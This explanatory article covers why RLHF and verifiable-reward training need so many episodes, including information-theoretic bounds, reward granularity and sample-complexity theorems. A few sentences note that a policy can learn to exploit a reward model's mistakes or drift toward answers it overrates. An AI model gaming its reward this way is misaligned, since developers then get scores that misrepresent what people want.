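# Sample inefficiency of reinforcement learning from human feedback: how many episodes language models need and why reward granularity matters

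## How a language model learns from preferences and rewards

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers train a second model on these choices to score any answer, then adjust the language model so that it writes high-scoring answers more often. The method became widely known with the release of ChatGPT, as Lambert (2025) recounts in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. RLHF is useful when people can recognize a good answer but cannot define it with a formula, as with tact or summarization.

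RLHF is sample-inefficient to the extent that it needs many judgements or many answers for the improvement it yields. One suspected cause is that the feedback carries little information, since an answer may be thousands of words long but usually receives a single score.

### From a pretrained model to preference labels

Training starts from a pretrained model, a neural network that has learned from a large body of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). Given a prompt $x$, the network assigns a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to every possible answer $y$ by multiplying the probabilities of the answer's successive tokens. A model used this way is called a *policy*. Developers usually first fine-tune it on example answers, so that it responds to a question instead of continuing the text, and keep a frozen copy of the fine-tuned model.

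They then sample two or more answers to each prompt and ask people which is better. Each judgement is called a *preference label*. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), who applied the method to language models in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, found in early trials that people struggled to score answers consistently on an absolute scale. On synthetic tasks, comparisons were almost as useful as absolute scores. Many projects let labelers say how strongly they prefer one answer, on a scale of five or eight points, but Lambert notes in *Preference Data* that before training, developers commonly reduce these ratings to a simple choice of one answer over the other.

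Labelers also disagree with each other. *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, by Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), reports that labelers agreed 72% of the time in its training data, where random choices would give 50%. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, reports almost the same figure, 73%, on a much wider range of tasks.

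### Measuring a label in bits

Entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is before anyone sees it. For outcomes with probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots$ it is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i ,$$

and the unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of exactly 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only 0.47 bits, because the result is seldom a surprise, and a coin with two heads has none. A label that picks one of two answers therefore conveys at most 1 bit, and it reaches that maximum only if either choice was equally likely beforehand and the labeler is never wrong.

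Labeling errors remove much of that bit. Suppose every comparison has a right answer and each labeler independently gets it wrong one time in six. Two labelers then agree 72% of the time, about the rate measured in the two projects. The odds that a single label is right are five to one, which leaves 0.65 bits of uncertainty, so the label provides only 0.35 bits of information. This is a rough estimate, because real error rates vary between pairs that are easy to judge and pairs that are close to a toss-up.

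The number of pairwise comparisons can overstate how much information a ranking provides. InstructGPT's labelers ranked between four and nine answers at a time. A ranking of nine contains 36 pairwise comparisons, but many of them follow from the others. Nine answers have 362,880 possible orders, so one ranking without ties conveys at most 18.5 bits.

### The reward model

A *reward model* turns the labels into a score for any answer, including answers nobody has read. It is normally a language model whose output layer developers have replaced with one that produces a single number, $r(x, y)$. To connect scores with choices they use the Bradley–Terry model, the assumption that the chance of preferring answer $i$ to answer $j$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

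$$P(i \succ j) = \sigma(r_i - r_j), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}} .$$

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of 2 points gives 88%. Adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. Training then adjusts the reward model to make the observed choices as probable as possible, which means minimizing

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big)$$

averaged over the labels, where $y_c$ is the chosen answer and $y_r$ the rejected one. If the reward model already puts the chosen answer 2 points ahead, the loss is 0.13 and the correction small. If it puts that answer 2 points behind, the loss is 2.13 and the correction is large.

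Developers usually train the reward model on the labels for only one pass, since a second pass tends to make it overfit the sample. Related comparisons can cause overfitting even within a single pass. When the InstructGPT team shuffled all the comparisons from its rankings into one pool, the reward model overfitted. Processing all the comparisons for a prompt together prevented this.

### Training the policy

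Next comes reinforcement learning proper. The policy writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and the score drives a small change to the policy's parameters. One complete answer, sampled and scored, is an *episode*. The simplest rule for the change is REINFORCE, which Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, sets out as the root of the later algorithms:

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,(r - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) .$$

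Here $\theta$ is the policy's parameters and $\alpha$ is the step size. The gradient at the end is the direction in which to move the parameters to make answer $y$ more likely. The term in brackets, the score minus a baseline $b$, is called the *advantage*. The update makes the answer more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Methods that use this rule are called policy-gradient methods.

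The baseline leaves the average update unchanged but makes individual updates much less erratic. If all scores lie between 8 and 10 and $b$ is zero, every update strongly raises the probability of the sampled answer, and good and bad answers differ only in the size of the increase. If $b$ is 9, updates lower the probability of answers that score below 9.

Early RLHF projects mostly used a more elaborate relative, proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO trains another network to predict a baseline at each token, and it stops pushing a token's probability once that probability has moved by more than a set fraction since the answer was sampled. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced, drops the extra network. It samples a group of $G$ answers to the same prompt and compares each with the rest:

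$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)} .$$

Left to itself, either method would drive the policy toward whatever the reward model happens to overrate. Developers therefore charge the policy for drifting from the frozen copy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. In the form that Ziegler and colleagues used, the reward becomes

$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} .$$

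The logarithm, averaged over the policy's own answers, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Stiennon and colleagues use the penalty to keep the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer and to keep its answers similar to those on which the reward model was trained. They set $\beta$ to 0.05. With that value, an answer that has become ten times as likely as it was under the frozen copy loses 0.12 points. People would prefer an answer with a lead of that size about 53% of the time. The penalty is therefore mild for any one answer, and it restrains the policy mainly where the gain in score is slight.

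### Four answers to one question

Take the prompt "What is 17 × 6?" and a group of four sampled answers. A program gives 1 point if the final number is 102 and 0 otherwise. The mean score is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, which gives these advantages:

| Answer | Working | Score | Advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10 × 6 = 60; 7 × 6 = 42; 60 + 42 = 102 | 1 | +1 |
| B | 10 × 6 = 60; 7 × 6 = 44; 60 + 44 = 102 | 1 | +1 |
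| C | 10 × 6 = 60; 7 × 6 = 42; 60 + 42 = 112 | 0 | −1 |
| D | 17 + 6 = 23 | 0 | −1 |

The update pushes the probability of answers A and B up and that of C and D down. But GRPO in this form applies one advantage to every token of an answer, including the errors in B, which is right only because its two errors cancel. On the second line of working, A and C both write 42 after identical text, so their pushes of +1 and −1 cancel exactly. B writes 44 there and gets +1 with nothing to offset it, so the group's net effect on that line is to make the wrong product more likely.

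This corrects itself over many groups, because answers that pass through 44 seldom reach 102. Training needs so many episodes in large part because it depends on this averaging.

The advantages also depend on how many answers in the group are correct. If one answer in four is correct, it gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong answer gets −0.58. If all four are correct or all four are wrong, every score equals the mean, so the advantages are zero and the group contributes nothing to the update, even though it took as much computation to generate.

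### A program as the judge

The example used a program where RLHF would use a reward model. This kind of training is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and its software checks a mathematical answer against a key or runs code against tests. RLVR and RLHF update the model with the same algorithms, as Lambert stresses in *Lecture 5* of a course on the subject. Lambert adds that developers now mix both kinds of reward so freely that the distinction is mostly useful for teaching.

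Much of the best evidence on episodes comes from RLVR, which is relevant to RLHF because both use the same optimizer. If a single right-or-wrong score per answer produces noisy updates even when the score is perfectly reliable, an unreliable score won't make them less noisy. RLVR's cleaner reward also lets experimenters study how many episodes the optimizer needs without reward errors confusing the result.

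Other findings may not carry over, because RLVR has no disagreement among labelers and no reward model whose mistakes the policy can learn to exploit. This is one reason many RLVR runs on mathematics leave out the KL penalty, though Lambert reports that it is coming back for long tasks with tools. A program also often gives a whole group of answers the same score, while a reward model almost never does. If a reward model scores four nearly equal answers 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.49, GRPO divides by the tiny standard deviation and produces advantages of +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The first and last are larger in magnitude than the advantages for right and wrong arithmetic answers. If the differences of 0.01 between scores are noise, dividing by the standard deviation amplifies that noise in the update.

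### Labels, episodes and computation

"Sample" can thus mean several things, which require different resources. A label takes a person's time. An episode consists of one answer from the policy and one score. Developers measure computation in tokens or graphics-processor hours (GPU-hours), and the amount depends on how long the answers are and how often training reuses them.

Suppose developers collect 50,000 preference labels and fit a reward model once. The reward model can then score a million episodes, twenty per label, without anyone reading them. Stiennon and colleagues used a similar ratio. Running another million episodes would take more computation but no more labels. It would add no information about what people want, because all of that information comes from the original 50,000 labels. The extra episodes would only help the policy fit the reward model more closely.

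Training for more episodes can require more labels, because a reward model becomes less reliable as the policy starts to write answers unlike the ones people compared. Ziegler and colleagues tested collecting new labels throughout training. For summaries of Reddit posts, labelers preferred the resulting policy to one trained with a fixed reward model 71% of the time. For the simpler task of continuing a text in a given style, the new labels made no clear difference. RLVR needs no preference labels, though someone has to supply the answer keys and tests.

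Computation can vary a hundredfold for the same number of episodes. A million summaries of 48 tokens each total 48 million tokens, while a million chains of reasoning of 10,000 tokens each total 10 billion. Generating the text often takes most of the computation. According to Lambert, generating answers for the open reasoning model Olmo 3 took 5 to 14 times as much computation as updating the model. A method that halves the number of labels may not reduce this computation, and one that needs fewer episodes may use more computation for each.

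### Two senses of granularity

Finer feedback can mean more levels in a score or more places in an answer that receive one. A binary reward has two levels, and a graded reward, such as partial credit from a judge, has more. If a judge reads the working in the four answers above and awards A 1 point, C 0.6, B 0.4 and D 0, the advantages become +1.39 for A, +0.28 for C, −0.28 for B and −1.39 for D. Answer B, whose mistakes happened to lead to the correct result, now becomes less likely, and C, with one mistake at the end, becomes more likely. The extra levels change the direction of the update for B and C as well as its size. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether the developer cares more about sound working or correct results.

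Rewarding several points in an answer lets training credit each part separately. A process reward model scores each step of reasoning, often as correct, neutral or incorrect. With step-level rewards, an update could directly make an error such as "7 × 6 = 44" less likely, whereas with a single score for the whole answer, training needs many other episodes to isolate the error. RLHF ordinarily gives one reward for a complete response, which Lambert lists among its main differences from standard reinforcement learning, where rewards often come at every step.

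The label a person gives and the score an episode earns can have different numbers of levels. A reward model gives every episode a finely graded score even when each label it was trained on was only a choice between two answers. The fine gradations come from the Bradley–Terry assumption and from patterns the reward model learned across many labels, so a score with three decimal places may still rest on very little human information.

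## How much one episode can teach: the information-theoretic bound

John Schulman, the lead author of the PPO paper, argued in September 2025 that an update from a single scored answer brings in very little information about the task, even if it adjusts all of a policy's billions of parameters. He made the argument in *LoRA Without Regret*, a research post from the AI company Thinking Machines. Nearly everything in the update comes from the policy's own sampled answer, and only the score comes from outside.

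### From the update rule to a limit in bits

For one episode, and leaving out the step size, the REINFORCE update is

$$G = S \cdot A, \qquad S = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x),$$

where $S$ is a vector with one entry per parameter and $A$ is the advantage, a single number. Let $R$ be the reward function, the rule that gives every answer its score and that the policy has to discover. The mutual information $I(G; R)$ measures, in bits, how much seeing $G$ reduces uncertainty about $R$. Let $h$ be the history, meaning the current policy and all earlier episodes, which the calculation takes as known. Then

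$$I(G; R \mid h) \;\le\; I\big((S, A); R \mid h\big) \;=\; I(A; R \mid S, h) \;\le\; H(A \mid h).$$

The first step uses the data processing inequality, the theorem that no calculation on data can increase the information the data contain about something else. Here the calculation is multiplying $S$ by $A$.

The equality in the middle holds because $S$ alone gives no new information about $R$. The policy writes its answer before anyone scores it, so a developer could compute $S$ without the answer key. Any new information about $R$ must therefore come from the advantage, and it cannot exceed the advantage's entropy. If the advantage can take $B$ different values, its entropy is at most $\log_2 B$, so a right-or-wrong score gives at most 1 bit per episode, regardless of answer length or model size. In GRPO, an advantage also depends on the other scores in the group, so the same argument limits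 the information in a whole group's update to the joint entropy of all its scores.

Thinking Machines presents this as an upper bound. How much a policy learns depends on where it starts, and a policy that never succeeds learns nothing because its advantage has zero entropy. The bound applies only to policy gradients. An agent that learned to predict its observations, such as the error message a program returns, could learn far more from the same episode. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) likewise attributes the limit to the single score rather than to reinforcement learning itself, and proposes also training on error messages and judges' written comments.

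### Pass rate and information

The entropy of a right-or-wrong score depends on the *pass rate* $p$, the probability that the current policy's answer to a prompt is correct:

$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

The table compares this with $-\log_2 p$, the information in being told the correct answer when the model had given that answer probability $p$.

| Pass rate | Bits from a right-or-wrong score | Episodes per bit | Bits from being told the answer |
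| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 2.1 | 3.3 |
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 12 | 6.6 |
| 0.001 | 0.011 | 88 | 10 |

As questions get harder, a policy gets more information from seeing the correct answer and less from being told whether its own answer was right. If each tenfold rise in the pass rate takes about the same amount of computation, as scaling laws for language models suggest, a policy that starts with a pass rate near zero spends most of its training at the low pass rates in the table's lower rows.

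A verdict can't be more informative than the correct answer, because anyone who knows the answer can work out the verdict. Above a pass rate of one half, the formulas seem to contradict this. At 0.9, the verdict gives 0.47 bits, while $-\log_2 p$ is only 0.15. But the figure of 0.15 applies when the model's most likely answer is correct. In the other tenth of cases, being told the answer gives more than 3 bits.

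*Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026), which proposes steering training toward a pass rate of one half, applies the entropy formula to groups of eight episodes. The entropy is 1 bit per episode when four answers are correct, 0.81 bits when two are and 0.54 bits when one is. Multiplying by eight gives the information in the group only if the outcomes are independent, which they are not on a mathematics problem with one correct result. If all eight answers end in 102, checking one shows whether the rest are correct. If all eight results differ, at most one can be correct, so there are only nine possible outcomes and the group provides at most 3.2 bits.

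Thinking Machines trained a model on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 answers to each. It estimated the information in the whole training run at 320,000 bits, allowing 1 bit per answer. But with one correct result per problem, 32 answers can give at most $\log_2 33$, or about 5 bits, so the upper bound for the run is closer to 50,000 bits.

Low pass rates also make the updates noisier. In any given direction, the signal-to-noise ratio of an episode's gradient is the gradient's mean divided by its typical size. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) proves that this ratio is at most $\sqrt{p}$, where $p$ is the pass rate, when correct answers score 1 and wrong ones 0. At a pass rate of 0.01, the ratio is at most 0.1. Averaging over $n$ episodes multiplies it by $\sqrt{n}$, so the signal needs at least roughly 100 episodes to match the noise.

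### Finding one answer among 100

Suppose exactly one of 100 possible answers is right and the learner has no idea which. Its uncertainty is $\log_2 100$, or 6.6 bits. Supervised learning, which trains on the correct answer itself, can remove all of it with one example. A learner that must guess and is told only "right" or "wrong" gains an average of 0.08 bits from its first guess. It needs about 50 tries on average if it never repeats a wrong guess, and 100 if it keeps guessing at random. A policy-gradient learner falls between the two, because each failure makes a wrong answer less likely without ruling it out.

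*Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL*, a blog post about 60 small training runs on memorizing one of $N$ numbers, supports the same contrast.

According to the post, the number of episodes needed stays constant when training reveals the correct number, but grows in proportion to $N$ when training reveals only whether an answer is right or wrong.

Now suppose the 100 answers are numbers in order, and the learner is told whether the right one is higher than its guess. Seven guesses are then enough to identify it. This feedback still has only two values, but each reply rules out about half of the remaining numbers and so gives nearly one bit. A right-or-wrong verdict gives much less because it is almost always "wrong".

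### More levels and more places

The same derivation covers graded rewards. A score with $k$ levels gives at most $\log_2 k$ bits, so five levels allow 2.3 bits and ten allow 3.3. Doubling the number of levels never adds more than 1 bit.

A score gives the most information it can only if every level is equally common. If nine episodes in ten get the same score on a five-level scale, and the rest spread evenly over the other four levels, the score gives 0.67 bits, less than a right-or-wrong score gives on a question the policy gets right about half the time. Extra levels help most where a binary reward is nearly always the same. On a programming task that the policy solves once in a thousand attempts, right-or-wrong scoring gives 0.011 bits per episode. If partial credit for passing some of the tests spread the attempts evenly over five levels, it would give about 200 times as much. That information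 would be about partial credit, so it would help with the full task only to the extent that attempts that pass more tests are closer to a solution.

The most information one episode can provide grows in proportion to the number of places scored in the answer, because the bits from each score add up. Marking each of 20 steps right or wrong could give 20 bits. It usually gives fewer, since many of the marks are easy to predict and an early mistake often makes later steps wrong too.

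### Errors in labels and scores

All these ceilings assume a reliable score. If both choices were equally likely beforehand, a binary label that is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$ gives $1 - H(\varepsilon)$ bits. A label that is wrong one time in four gives at most 0.19 bits, so it takes more than five such labels to match one perfect label.

Extra score levels don't help if the judge can't tell them apart. A judge who picks the right one of five equally common levels half the time, and otherwise picks one of the other four at random, gives 0.32 bits per score out of a possible 2.3. A reliable judge who only sorted answers into a better and a worse half would give 1 bit, about three times as much.

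A checker's errors remove a larger share of the information when successes are rare. With a pass rate of 0.01, a perfect checker gives 0.08 bits per episode. A checker that errs one time in twenty gives 0.037 bits, and about five in six of the answers it passes are wrong. Its verdicts are harder to predict than the perfect checker's, with an entropy of 0.32 bits, because its errors are unpredictable.

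Entropy is thus only an upper limit on information. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) applies this point to preference labels. A labeler who tosses a coin produces labels that have the maximum entropy of 1 bit but carry no information. Xing notes that labelers might split evenly between two answers because the answers are about equally good, or because one is much worse in a way that is hard to notice, such as a subtle factual error in fluent prose. The Bradley–Terry model treats both cases as a small difference in reward. In Xing's model, halving the attention that labelers give to the relevant difference cuts the information in a label to roughly a quarter.

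### Scoring more episodes with the same reward model

In RLHF, the bound limits the bits an episode can provide about the reward model. Episodes scored by a fixed reward model add no new information about people's preferences. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) makes this point with the data processing inequality. The reward model is computed from the preference labels, and the scores are computed from the reward model and the sampled answers, so neither can contain more information about people's preferences than the labels and the pretrained model already held.

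At the earlier estimate of 0.35 bits per label for labelers who agree 72% of the time, 50,000 labels provide at most 17,500 bits of new information about preferences.

Even if sampling adds no information, training a reward model and then sampling against it usually gives better results than fitting the policy directly to the labels, as direct preference optimization (DPO) does. Swamy and colleagues prove that the two methods lead to the same policy under ideal conditions, which include perfect optimization and a reward model that can represent exactly the same preferences as the policy. Of the explanations they considered for the gap in practice, their summarization experiments best supported the idea that judging an answer is often simpler than writing one. A simple reward model is easier to learn from limited labels, and reinforcement learning then has to search only among policies that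 score well under it. On this account, the extra episodes use computation to learn a better policy from the same labels.

### Bits per token, compared with pretraining

Reasoning episodes are long, so the information per token is even smaller. Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) compares this with pretraining. Picking one token out of a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits. Knowing how common each token is reduces that to about 11, and once a model can use the context, the next token provides about 3 bits. As a rough check, the essay assumes that GPT-4 has about $10^{12}$ parameters, which occupy $3 \times 10^{13}$ bits, and that it was trained on $10^{13}$ tokens, so it has room to store 3 bits per token.

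The essay assumes that reinforcement learning episodes are longer than 10,000 tokens, based on the published lengths of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. One bit per episode is then less than 0.0001 bits per token, at least 30,000 times less than in pretraining. For agents that generate a million tokens before anyone checks the result, it is millions of times less.

The figure of 3 bits per token is uncertain. Thinking Machines puts the usual figure for language-model datasets at about 1 bit, but the gap is so wide that a factor of three hardly matters. More importantly, Oxford AIGI cautions that the figures for token prediction and reinforcement learning are both upper limits, and a model may learn much less than either allows. Graded rewards could raise the limit for reinforcement learning, in theory to 32 bits for a score stored as a 32-bit number, though Oxford AIGI doubts that a model could use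 more than a few of those bits. Some information is also of little use, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board.

### Bits of unequal value

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative essay, bases its main objection on the last of these caveats. It argues that most of what pretraining teaches about the next token is irrelevant to whether an answer will succeed, and so is largely noise for any particular task, whereas the single bit in a reward is about success. The essay accepts the ceiling itself and concludes that reinforcement learning can quickly improve a strong pretrained model but could never teach a model language from scratch.

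As evidence, the essay cites the experience that policy gradients beat supervised training on the policy's own successful answers, even though supervised training learns from every token. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because both methods receive the same information. The policy wrote those tokens itself, so by Schulman's argument they contain nothing new about the task, and selecting the successful answers adds only the information in their scores. Any difference in learning speed therefore comes from how the methods use that information.

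A rare success should change a model more than a common one because it carries more information. A success with a probability of one in a million gives 20 bits, and one with a probability of one in ten gives 3.3. The entropies in the table, however, are averages over successes and failures, weighted by probability. At a pass rate of 0.01, a success gives 6.6 bits and a failure gives 0.014, so the average is 0.08 bits.

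Whether the update reflects this depends on the algorithm. Plain REINFORCE multiplies $S$ by the advantage alone, so two answers with the same advantage get the same weight even if the policy gave one a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.01. GRPO partly accounts for rarity, since a single success among 16 answers gets an advantage of +3.87, while eight successes get +1 each.

### A test on handwritten digits

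Osband (2026), in *Delightful Policy Gradient*, tested a rule that takes rarity into account directly. It multiplies each term of the update by

$$w = \sigma(A \cdot \ell), \qquad \ell = -\ln \pi_\theta(y \mid x),$$

where $\ell$ is the surprisal of the sampled answer and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. A success with an advantage of +1 and a probability of 0.01 gets a weight of 0.99, and one with a probability of 0.9 gets 0.53. A failure with an advantage of −1 and a probability of 0.01 gets only 0.01, on the reasoning that the policy already avoids that answer.

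The test used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. A small network guessed the digit in each image and learned only whether the guess was right. Osband compared the new rule with the standard policy gradient and with supervised learning, which saw the correct digit every time. For an untrained network, the correct digit provides 3.3 bits of information and a right-or-wrong verdict provides 0.47. All three methods used the same network and optimizer and batches of 100 images, and the results were averaged over 100 runs. Supervised learning did best, and the new rule closed roughly half the gap between the standard policy gradient and supervised learning.

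The new rule received no more information per guess than the standard one, so a shortage of bits can't fully explain why the standard rule does worse. One cause is noise from rare failures, which averages out with more guesses. A second cause, which more guesses don't remove, is that the standard gradient weights each image by the network's current chance of getting it right. An image that the network gets right 99% of the time therefore counts about twice as much as one it gets right 50% of the time. Supervised learning weights all images equally, and the new rule comes closer to that.

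To separate the two causes, Osband had the network make many guesses per image. With a baseline equal to the network's estimate of its success, the new rule did as well with one guess as the standard gradient would with unlimited guesses. The remaining half of the gap may come from missing information, but the new rule only partly evens out the weights, so the experiment doesn't show how much of it does.

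MNIST is much simpler than language-model training because it has only ten possible answers, one guess per episode and feedback that is always correct. The standard method in the test also didn't divide by the standard deviation as GRPO does, and that division may already provide some of the new rule's benefit. The new rule also outperformed the standard one in training small transformers to reverse token sequences, but Osband leaves open whether the gains extend to RLHF and large models.

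Some episodes can teach much more than others. In a follow-up, *Does This Gradient Spark Joy?*, Osband (2026) ranked the guesses in each batch by $A \cdot \ell$ and trained the network on only the top 3%. The network still learned faster than it did with the standard method, which used every guess.

The follow-up also warns that a rare success may be luck. A slot machine that pays \$50 one time in a hundred is worth half as much on average as one that always pays \$1, but a win makes it look like the better machine. When Osband added random noise to the reward for guessing one particular digit, the new rule beat the standard one at low noise but failed abruptly once the noise was about as large as the reward for a correct guess, while the standard rule got worse gradually. RLHF scores are unreliable in this way whenever a reward model overrates an unusual kind of answer. With the checker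 that errs one time in twenty and a pass rate of 0.01, a rule that amplifies rare successes would mostly amplify the checker's mistakes.

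## What learning theory says about the number of comparisons and episodes

Limits on information set a lower bound on the number of labels or episodes needed, and learning theorists also work out how many are enough. Most of their theorems have the same form: under certain assumptions, a method that uses $n$ samples ends with an error of at most $\varepsilon$, except with a small probability $\delta$. A policy's error is usually the gap between its average reward and the best policy's. Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, call a policy $\varepsilon$-accurate if that gap is at most $\varepsilon$.

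Suppose developers want to measure how often people prefer a new policy's answers to an old one's. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard theorem about averages,

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

independent labels put the measured rate within $\varepsilon$ of the true one with probability at least $1-\delta$. An error of at most 5 percentage points with 95% confidence takes 738 labels. Cutting the error to 1 point takes 25 times as many, but raising the confidence to 99.9% only about doubles the number.

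Theorems about RLHF need stronger assumptions and usually leave a constant unspecified, so they show how the number of samples grows as a task gets harder but seldom give the number itself. Lower bounds show that no method, or no method of a certain kind, can succeed with fewer than a given number of samples.

### What one comparison reveals about a reward gap

Fisher information measures how precisely data can determine an unknown number. Here the unknown is the gap $\Delta$ between two answers' rewards. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a labeler prefers the first answer with probability $s = \sigma(\Delta)$. Let $y$ be 1 if that happens and 0 otherwise. The log-probability of the label is

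$$y \log s + (1-y)\log(1-s).$$

The slope of $s$ with respect to $\Delta$ is $s(1-s)$, so the derivative of the log-probability simplifies to $y - s$. The Fisher information is the average square of this derivative, which is the variance of $y$:

$$I(\Delta) = \mathbb{E}\big[(y-s)^2\big] = s(1-s).$$

By the Cramér–Rao bound, no unbiased estimate of the gap from $n$ labels has a variance below $1/(n\,s(1-s))$. The last column of the table gives the smallest $n$ this bound allows for a standard error of 0.1 points.

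| Reward gap | Preference probability | Fisher information | Labels needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 400 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.105 | 950 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 5,700 |
| 6 | 0.9975 | 0.0025 | 41,000 |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 0.0003 | 300,000 |

A gap of 4 requires about 14 times as many labels as a gap of zero, and each additional point beyond 4 multiplies the number by about 2.7.

Training seldom needs the exact size of a large reward gap. At a gap of 4, a single label puts the two answers in the right order 98% of the time. The loss of information matters when people compare two good answers only with a poor one. Suppose answers A, B and C have rewards of 5, 4 and 0. People prefer A to C 99.3% of the time and B to C 98.2% of the time, so comparisons with C hardly distinguish A from B. Measuring the reward difference between A and B with a standard error of 0.5 takes about 20 labels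 if people compare them directly, and more than 1,600 if they compare each with C.

### The main result for labels collected in advance

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features of the prompt and answer. In a language model, the features could be the outputs of the last hidden layer. Zhu and colleagues estimate the weights from $n$ comparisons by maximum likelihood, as reward-model training does, and then choose a policy cautiously. Leaving out a small regularization term, the policy's shortfall is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, at most

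$$C \cdot \Lambda \cdot \frac{1}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{n}} .$$

Here $C$ is an unspecified constant, $\Lambda$ measures how poorly the data cover good answers, and $\gamma$ is the value of $s(1-s)$ at the largest reward the assumptions allow. Quadrupling the number of labels halves the bound. The number of labels needed for a given bound grows as $1/\gamma^2$, so raising the largest allowed reward from 4 to 8 multiplies that number by about 2,800.

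Part of this growth comes from the method of proof. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) reduces the factor $1/\gamma$ in the error bound to its square root, so the same change in range multiplies the number of labels the bound requires by about 53. The bound is still exponential in the range. Zhu and colleagues prove that no method can reduce the worst-case shortfall below a constant times $\Lambda\sqrt{d/n}$. This lower bound doesn't contain $\gamma$, so it doesn't show how much of the exponential factor is unavoidable.

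The coverage term $\Lambda$ is large when the data contain few comparisons that bear on the answers the best policy would give. Zhu and colleagues construct a case with only four answers in which picking the answer with the highest estimated reward leaves an average shortfall of at least 0.1, however many labels there are. The estimated reward is unreliable for an answer that appears in few comparisons, and the answer with the highest estimate is often one whose reward is overestimated. Their cautious method subtracts a margin for uncertainty from each policy's estimated reward, and its shortfall shrinks toward zero as labels accumulate. They see the KL penalty as a practical substitute, since it keeps the policy near answers that the data cover.

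For rankings of $K$ answers, Zhu and colleagues compare fitting the reward to the probability of the whole ranking with splitting the ranking into pairs, as InstructGPT did. Both methods converge on the true reward, and with enough data the whole-ranking method has the smaller variance. However, the proven bounds are a poor guide to how much rankings help. The bound for the whole-ranking method contains an extra factor of $K^4$ in the number of rankings needed, which they consider an artifact of the proof. The bound for split rankings shrinks no faster with $n$ rankings of nine answers than with $n$ single comparisons.

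### Keeping comparisons informative

Online RLHF collects new labels as the policy changes, which gives developers a choice of what to compare. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, trace the exponential factor to an approximation:

$$\text{error in reward gap} \approx \frac{\text{error in preference probability}}{s(1-s)} .$$

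Labels measure the preference probability $s$ directly, so the error in estimating $s$ shrinks at the usual rate. Dividing by $s(1-s)$ then makes this error far larger if the two answers differ greatly in quality.

Their algorithm compares each new answer with one from a second policy, and periodically replaces that second policy with the latest result of training. Even a poor yardstick lets the learner find a policy that beats it by a constant amount. About $R$ rounds of replacement, where $R$ is the reward range, therefore bring the yardstick close enough to the best policy for comparisons to stay informative. Ignoring logarithms of $\varepsilon$, $d$ and $R$, the number of labels grows as

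$$\frac{d\,R^7 \log |\mathcal{R}|}{\varepsilon^2},$$

where $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of candidate reward functions. The proof assumes that the true reward is among the candidates, that preference probabilities are linear in $d$ known features, and that the KL penalty is very weak.

This result shows that the number of comparisons need not grow exponentially with the reward range, but the new method may not need fewer labels at ordinary ranges. If the constants were equal, $R^7$ would exceed $e^R$ until the range reached about 21, where people would prefer the worse answer less than once in a billion comparisons. Against a bound that grows as $e^{2R}$, the crossover would be at about 6.6.

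Li and Yan (2025) prove in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* that some exploration methods fail for exponentially long periods. These methods are based on optimism, which means they favor answers whose reward could still turn out to be high. In one example, there are three possible answers, with rewards of 1, 0 and 0. The method measures uncertainty about each answer relative to a fixed mix that consists mostly of the best answer, but people compare two answers from the current policy. If the best answer doesn't come up at the start, the other two look promising because nobody has compared them with it. The policy keeps sampling those two, and comparing them with each other doesn't resolve the uncertainty.

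The policy has at least a 16% chance of staying half a point or more below the best possible value throughout the first $e^{r_{\max}/\beta}/2$ rounds, where $r_{\max}$ is the highest reward the method allows and $\beta$ is the strength of the KL penalty. If $r_{\max}$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.05, that is about 240 million comparisons for a choice among three answers.

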